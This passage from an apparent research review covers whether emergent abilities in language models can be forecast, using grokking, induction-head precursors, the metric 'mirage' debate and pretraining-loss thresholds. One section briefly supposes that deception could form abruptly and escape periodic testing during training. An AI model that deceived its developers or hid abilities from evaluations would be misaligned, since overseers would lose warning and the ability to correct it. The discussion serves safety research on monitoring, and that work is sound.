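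Olsson's group also found causal evidence for the link by changing the architecture so that the attention calculation included the previous-token step. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and the jump came earlier in deeper models. A previous-token head is therefore a plausible early sign of induction that researchers can look for during training.

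### Howe's forecasts

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each model acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10.

The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the jump. For comparison, Howe used a rule based on training loss and chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. That rule had the same rank correlation but a median lead of 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the methods on correlation alone and admits that this was a mistake, since a signal can rank the runs perfectly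 and give almost no warning.

Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule publicly before training any new models. The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was right in all 10 runs on a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 out of 10 runs on a new artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms on the three blocked models in either test.

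Howe then tested the rule on a language designed to break it, in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads were useful on their own in this language, so they formed whether or not induction was possible, and the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs that could not acquire induction. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement, at the same check, in how well the model copied repeated material. In the 10 runs that did acquire induction, the combined signal ranked the acquisition times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination beforehand, which makes it more convincing than a fix found afterwards. But designing it required knowing how previous-token heads contribute to induction, and a different language might need a different fix.

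The assumption of a fixed delay between the alarm and the jump failed as well. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the jump, typically about 84%. A new rule based on this put the jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in all 5 runs at a learning rate that Howe hadn't used before. The new rule is less precise than the old one. After an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a window of 1,250 steps instead of 300. Nobody knows why the fraction should be constant, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

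All of these forecasts concern one ability in very small models trained on artificial languages. Howe also examined published checkpoints from three families of larger language models, and in each family the previous-token head appeared before induction. But the five Pythia models all jumped at the same point in training, so Howe couldn't use them to test whether the method predicts differences between runs. The advance registration was in Howe's own public repository, not with a third party.

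To apply the method to another ability, researchers would need a known precursor, a set of similar training runs for calibration, and some models that cannot learn the ability. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have only one training run of each.

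## How the result is used in arguments about emergent abilities

The modular-addition result supports a heuristic for much larger models. When an ability seems to appear suddenly, the heuristic is to look for a smoother quantity inside the network before concluding that nothing was happening earlier. People concerned about AI risk have drawn both a hopeful and a worrying conclusion from the result.

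### A hopeful reading and a worrying one

On the hopeful reading, dangerous abilities also build up inside a model before they show in its behaviour, so developers could monitor the internals and see one coming. How they would do it depends on how far mechanistic interpretability gets, and Nanda and colleagues describe three scenarios:

- Researchers learn to reverse-engineer large models well enough to explain much of what they do. They could then repeat the modular-addition analysis and use parts of each mechanism as progress measures. Nanda's group thinks it unclear whether this will happen, or whether explanations that humans can follow even exist for all of a large model's behaviour.
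- Researchers fully understand only small models and recover fragments of large ones. Lessons from the small models could still guide the design of measures that track parts of a large model's behaviour. Nanda's group finds this relatively plausible, since the work on induction heads proceeded in much this way.
- Researchers can't understand the mechanisms of large models at all. They might still build measures from the output of automated interpretability tools, even if nobody could interpret that output, or find measures that work for any task by testing candidates on many small networks.

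The worrying reading comes from Nanda and Tom Lieberum's 2022 post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They speculate that most circuits form abruptly, in "phase changes", as induction heads do. A large model's loss would still fall smoothly because it averages over many circuits that form at different times. They saw this on a small scale in a transformer learning to add five-digit numbers, where each of the answer's six digits had its own sudden drop in loss. In the version Nanda and colleagues later published, the drop for the leading digit began around step 150 and the next digit's around step 270. The second drop was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first.

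If deception forms in the same way, developers may get few warning shots, meaning minor incidents that reveal a problem before it becomes serious. Regular testing during training would catch a model whose first attempts at deception were clumsy, but not one that went from no attempts to lying better than any human between tests.

Both readings could be right, because an ability can build up slowly inside a model and still appear suddenly in its behaviour. But the hopeful reading requires measures that move early, and some don't. For example, in the 2022 post, the forerunner of restricted loss also had a phase change, between roughly epochs 8,000 and 12,000.

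Nanda and Lieberum call the worrying reading highly speculative. They argue that an ability like deception may need many different circuits, so it could still develop gradually. Whether the score would also rise gradually depends on how the circuits combine. If each of ten circuits handles a tenth of the cases, the score rises in ten small steps, but if every case needs all ten, it stays at zero until the last one forms.

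### Does the metric create the jump?

Test answers with many parts behave like the second case, which is the basis of the best-known argument against emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

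| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the gain in per-token accuracy. The exact-match rate hardly moves at first and then shoots up. A small test set exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true rate of 0.001 will probably score zero on 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether. (Errors on successive tokens aren't really independent, as Schaeffer's group acknowledges, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.)

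"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens would need changing turned the jumps into smooth improvements. Keeping exact match but generating more test questions showed that even the smallest model was above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the abilities listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading is also discontinuous, because with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

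Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the findings could perhaps end the concern about larger models being unpredictable. The paper more cautiously says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Even when the metric explains a jump, the jump can matter in practice. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps in a row fails at the first mistake, so exact match is the right way to score it, but the smoother metric gives a better forecast. An evaluator who saw per-token accuracy rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would have good reason to expect the whole attack to start working soon.

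The argument doesn't cover grokking. The answer in modular addition is a single token, so the score isn't a product of several token probabilities. Schaeffer's group recommends continuous measures such as cross-entropy, and their model assumes that cross-entropy improves smoothly, but in grokking the test cross-entropy drops suddenly when accuracy jumps. Restricted and excluded loss change more smoothly, and they also score the network's outputs, but nobody could have chosen them without first working out that the network uses waves to add.

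### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can make steady gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the answer has only one part. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects that discontinuities remain on several tasks under the alternative metrics, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. The survey also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer's group used to detect jumps, which divides a model family's total improvement by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, below the cut-off of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump.

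The most substantial reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens during pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

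Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, improved earlier, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts 0.25 on the right option and 0.75 on one wrong option has a Brier score of 1.125. Spreading the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options improves the score to 0.75, even though the right option still gets 0.25.

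This is good evidence that the flat stretch is real on some tests. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold. It does not show whether anything relevant was forming inside the models while scores were flat, since Du's group measured only the models' outputs and loss.

### From one training run to models of different sizes

Nanda's group followed a single network through training, whereas researchers usually define emergence by comparing models of different sizes. Applying the result to emergence in that sense needs a further argument. During training, each version of the network is a slight modification of the previous one, so a partly formed circuit can persist and grow. But developers normally train a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model separately, each from its own random starting weights, so the smaller model may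 not contain an early version of a circuit found in the larger one.

Nanda and Lieberum thought the step natural because a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one trained on less. Du's group has better evidence for it. They trained 28 more models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores on the twelve tests, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this holds generally, a jump at a certain size is a jump at a certain loss, and a large model passes through that loss during training. Developers would then do better to look for an ability that is still forming in the large model's checkpoints than in a finished smaller model.

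The result holds only for a fixed body of text, tokenization method and architecture, so the same loss doesn't mean the same thing in two companies' models. Two models with equal scores may also work differently inside, and a progress measure built on a particular circuit requires them to work the same way. Nobody knew that the threshold was 2.2 until some models had crossed it. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, so their scores couldn't be used to predict where improvement would start.

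### From repeated examples to pretraining

The modular-addition network saw the same training pairs over and over, whereas a language model typically sees most of its training text about once. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* answers "Probably not" to the question of whether grokking is relevant to large models, both because of this difference and because repetition can badly damage their performance.

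The experiments on small networks show that phase changes can occur without grokking. When the five-digit addition network got fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but the loss for individual digits still dropped suddenly. When the researchers restricted the network to 700 examples, it grokked. The same happened with 512 examples on a task about repeating sequences. Phase changes are therefore more likely than grokking to carry over to large models.

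Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that grokking occurs in pretraining, in a local form. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low, and measured generalization by accuracy on benchmarks in maths, code, common sense and chemistry. They found no single moment when the whole model grokked. But when they grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and matched each group with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on those questions rose sharply some time after the loss had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material.

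There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, Li and colleagues changed the definition of grokking to fit pretraining. A model's loss on a text can be low before it has trained on that text. They call this memorization but concede that earlier work might have counted it as generalization. Second, the leaps are sharp largely because they grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly every time. A question that became reliably correct at the sixth checkpoint must have been wrong at the fifth, so accuracy within its group will leap even if the benchmark as a whole improves gradually. The delay is the more informative finding, but ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of it.

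The study also proposes two measures of how texts are routed through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends its input to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. After memorization, different texts began to take more similar routes, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures had correlations with benchmark accuracy of at least 0.92 in absolute value in all four subjects, while training loss was an unreliable guide to accuracy. But Li's group calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The measures may therefore be a way to follow an improvement already under way with little computation, but the correlations don't show whether they would have given warning of it.

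In his later review of the 2022 post, Nanda calls it misleading to treat grokking as a key insight into how language models learn. He describes it as a fragile, transitional state that requires heavy overtraining and just the right settings. He sees some hints that individual circuits form in sudden transitions, but wants much more evidence from real models. He expects "true reasoning" to be a mix of many circuits, each with its own transition, rather than something a model suddenly groks. He also says that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He values the work mainly as proof that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network at all.

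### Do language models learn skills in a predictable order?

Researchers have since found some of the evidence Nanda asked for, though it concerns the order in which skills appear more than the circuits behind them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that language models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills coming before combinations of them. They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task, using models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

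Models learned skills in a similar order even when they were trained on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, simple changes to words followed, and multi-step arithmetic came late. As in the dispute over mirages, the result depends on the measure used. Agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach that point early without performing the task well.

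For advance warning, the relation between simple and composite skills matters most. If a dangerous ability combines harmless ones, the appearance of the harmless ones could warn that the dangerous one is coming. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. An evaluator who waited for every component to appear would therefore have been late in more than a quarter of the cases.

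Liu's group also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using any test results for that task. They extracted a vector from the model's internal activity on the task, found other tasks with similar vectors, and combined those tasks' learning curves. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This links skills to internal activity in real language models, as the heuristic requires. But the vector comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can only reconstruct the learning curve once a model can already do the task.
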